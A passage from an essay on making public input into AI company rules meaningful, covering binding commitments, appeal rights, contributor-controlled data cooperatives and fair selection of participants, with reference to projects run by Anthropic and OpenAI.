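| Effect | The company considers the result | The company must follow the result, or may refuse only for reasons fixed in advance |
| Contest | People can send feedback | People can appeal to an independent body that can order a correction |
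| Data | The company keeps people's answers or publishes them | Contributors decide who may use their answers, and on what terms |

The agenda is the easiest of these for a company to share, because the company can still ignore the answers. According to a speech on PDIS, a Taiwanese government website, an earlier project with OpenAI let about 1,000 Americans help set the agenda for an online forum. A company would give up much more by letting the public ask whether a model should exist than by letting people suggest topics.

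Public input can bind a company only through a contract or a law, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The binding rules also have to cover the uses that matter. A public vote on the rules for Claude would have had no effect on the Pentagon dispute if those rules didn't apply to military models.

A right to contest a result would have helped the participants in OpenAI's survey. OpenAI gave reasons for refusing some of their requests, but participants could not appeal to an independent body or correct a proposal that misstated their views.

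Anthropic and OpenAI both published data from their projects, so critics can check the analysis and other developers can use the data. But publishing the data doesn't give contributors ownership of it. They can't take it back or stop a company from using it in a product they oppose. If contributors held the data jointly, for example through a cooperative, they could refuse to license it until a developer met their conditions. That would give them bargaining power that didn't depend on the developer's goodwill, at least while the data was hard to replace.

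Who takes part also matters more when participants have more power. If OpenAI had promised to obey its 2025 survey, about a thousand people who could read English, a third of them from the United States, would have set rules for users all over the world. Their answers were still useful as advice. A binding decision would need a fairer way of choosing participants and a narrower subject. For example, a panel of Indian patients drawn by lottery could set the pass mark for a health chatbot in India.
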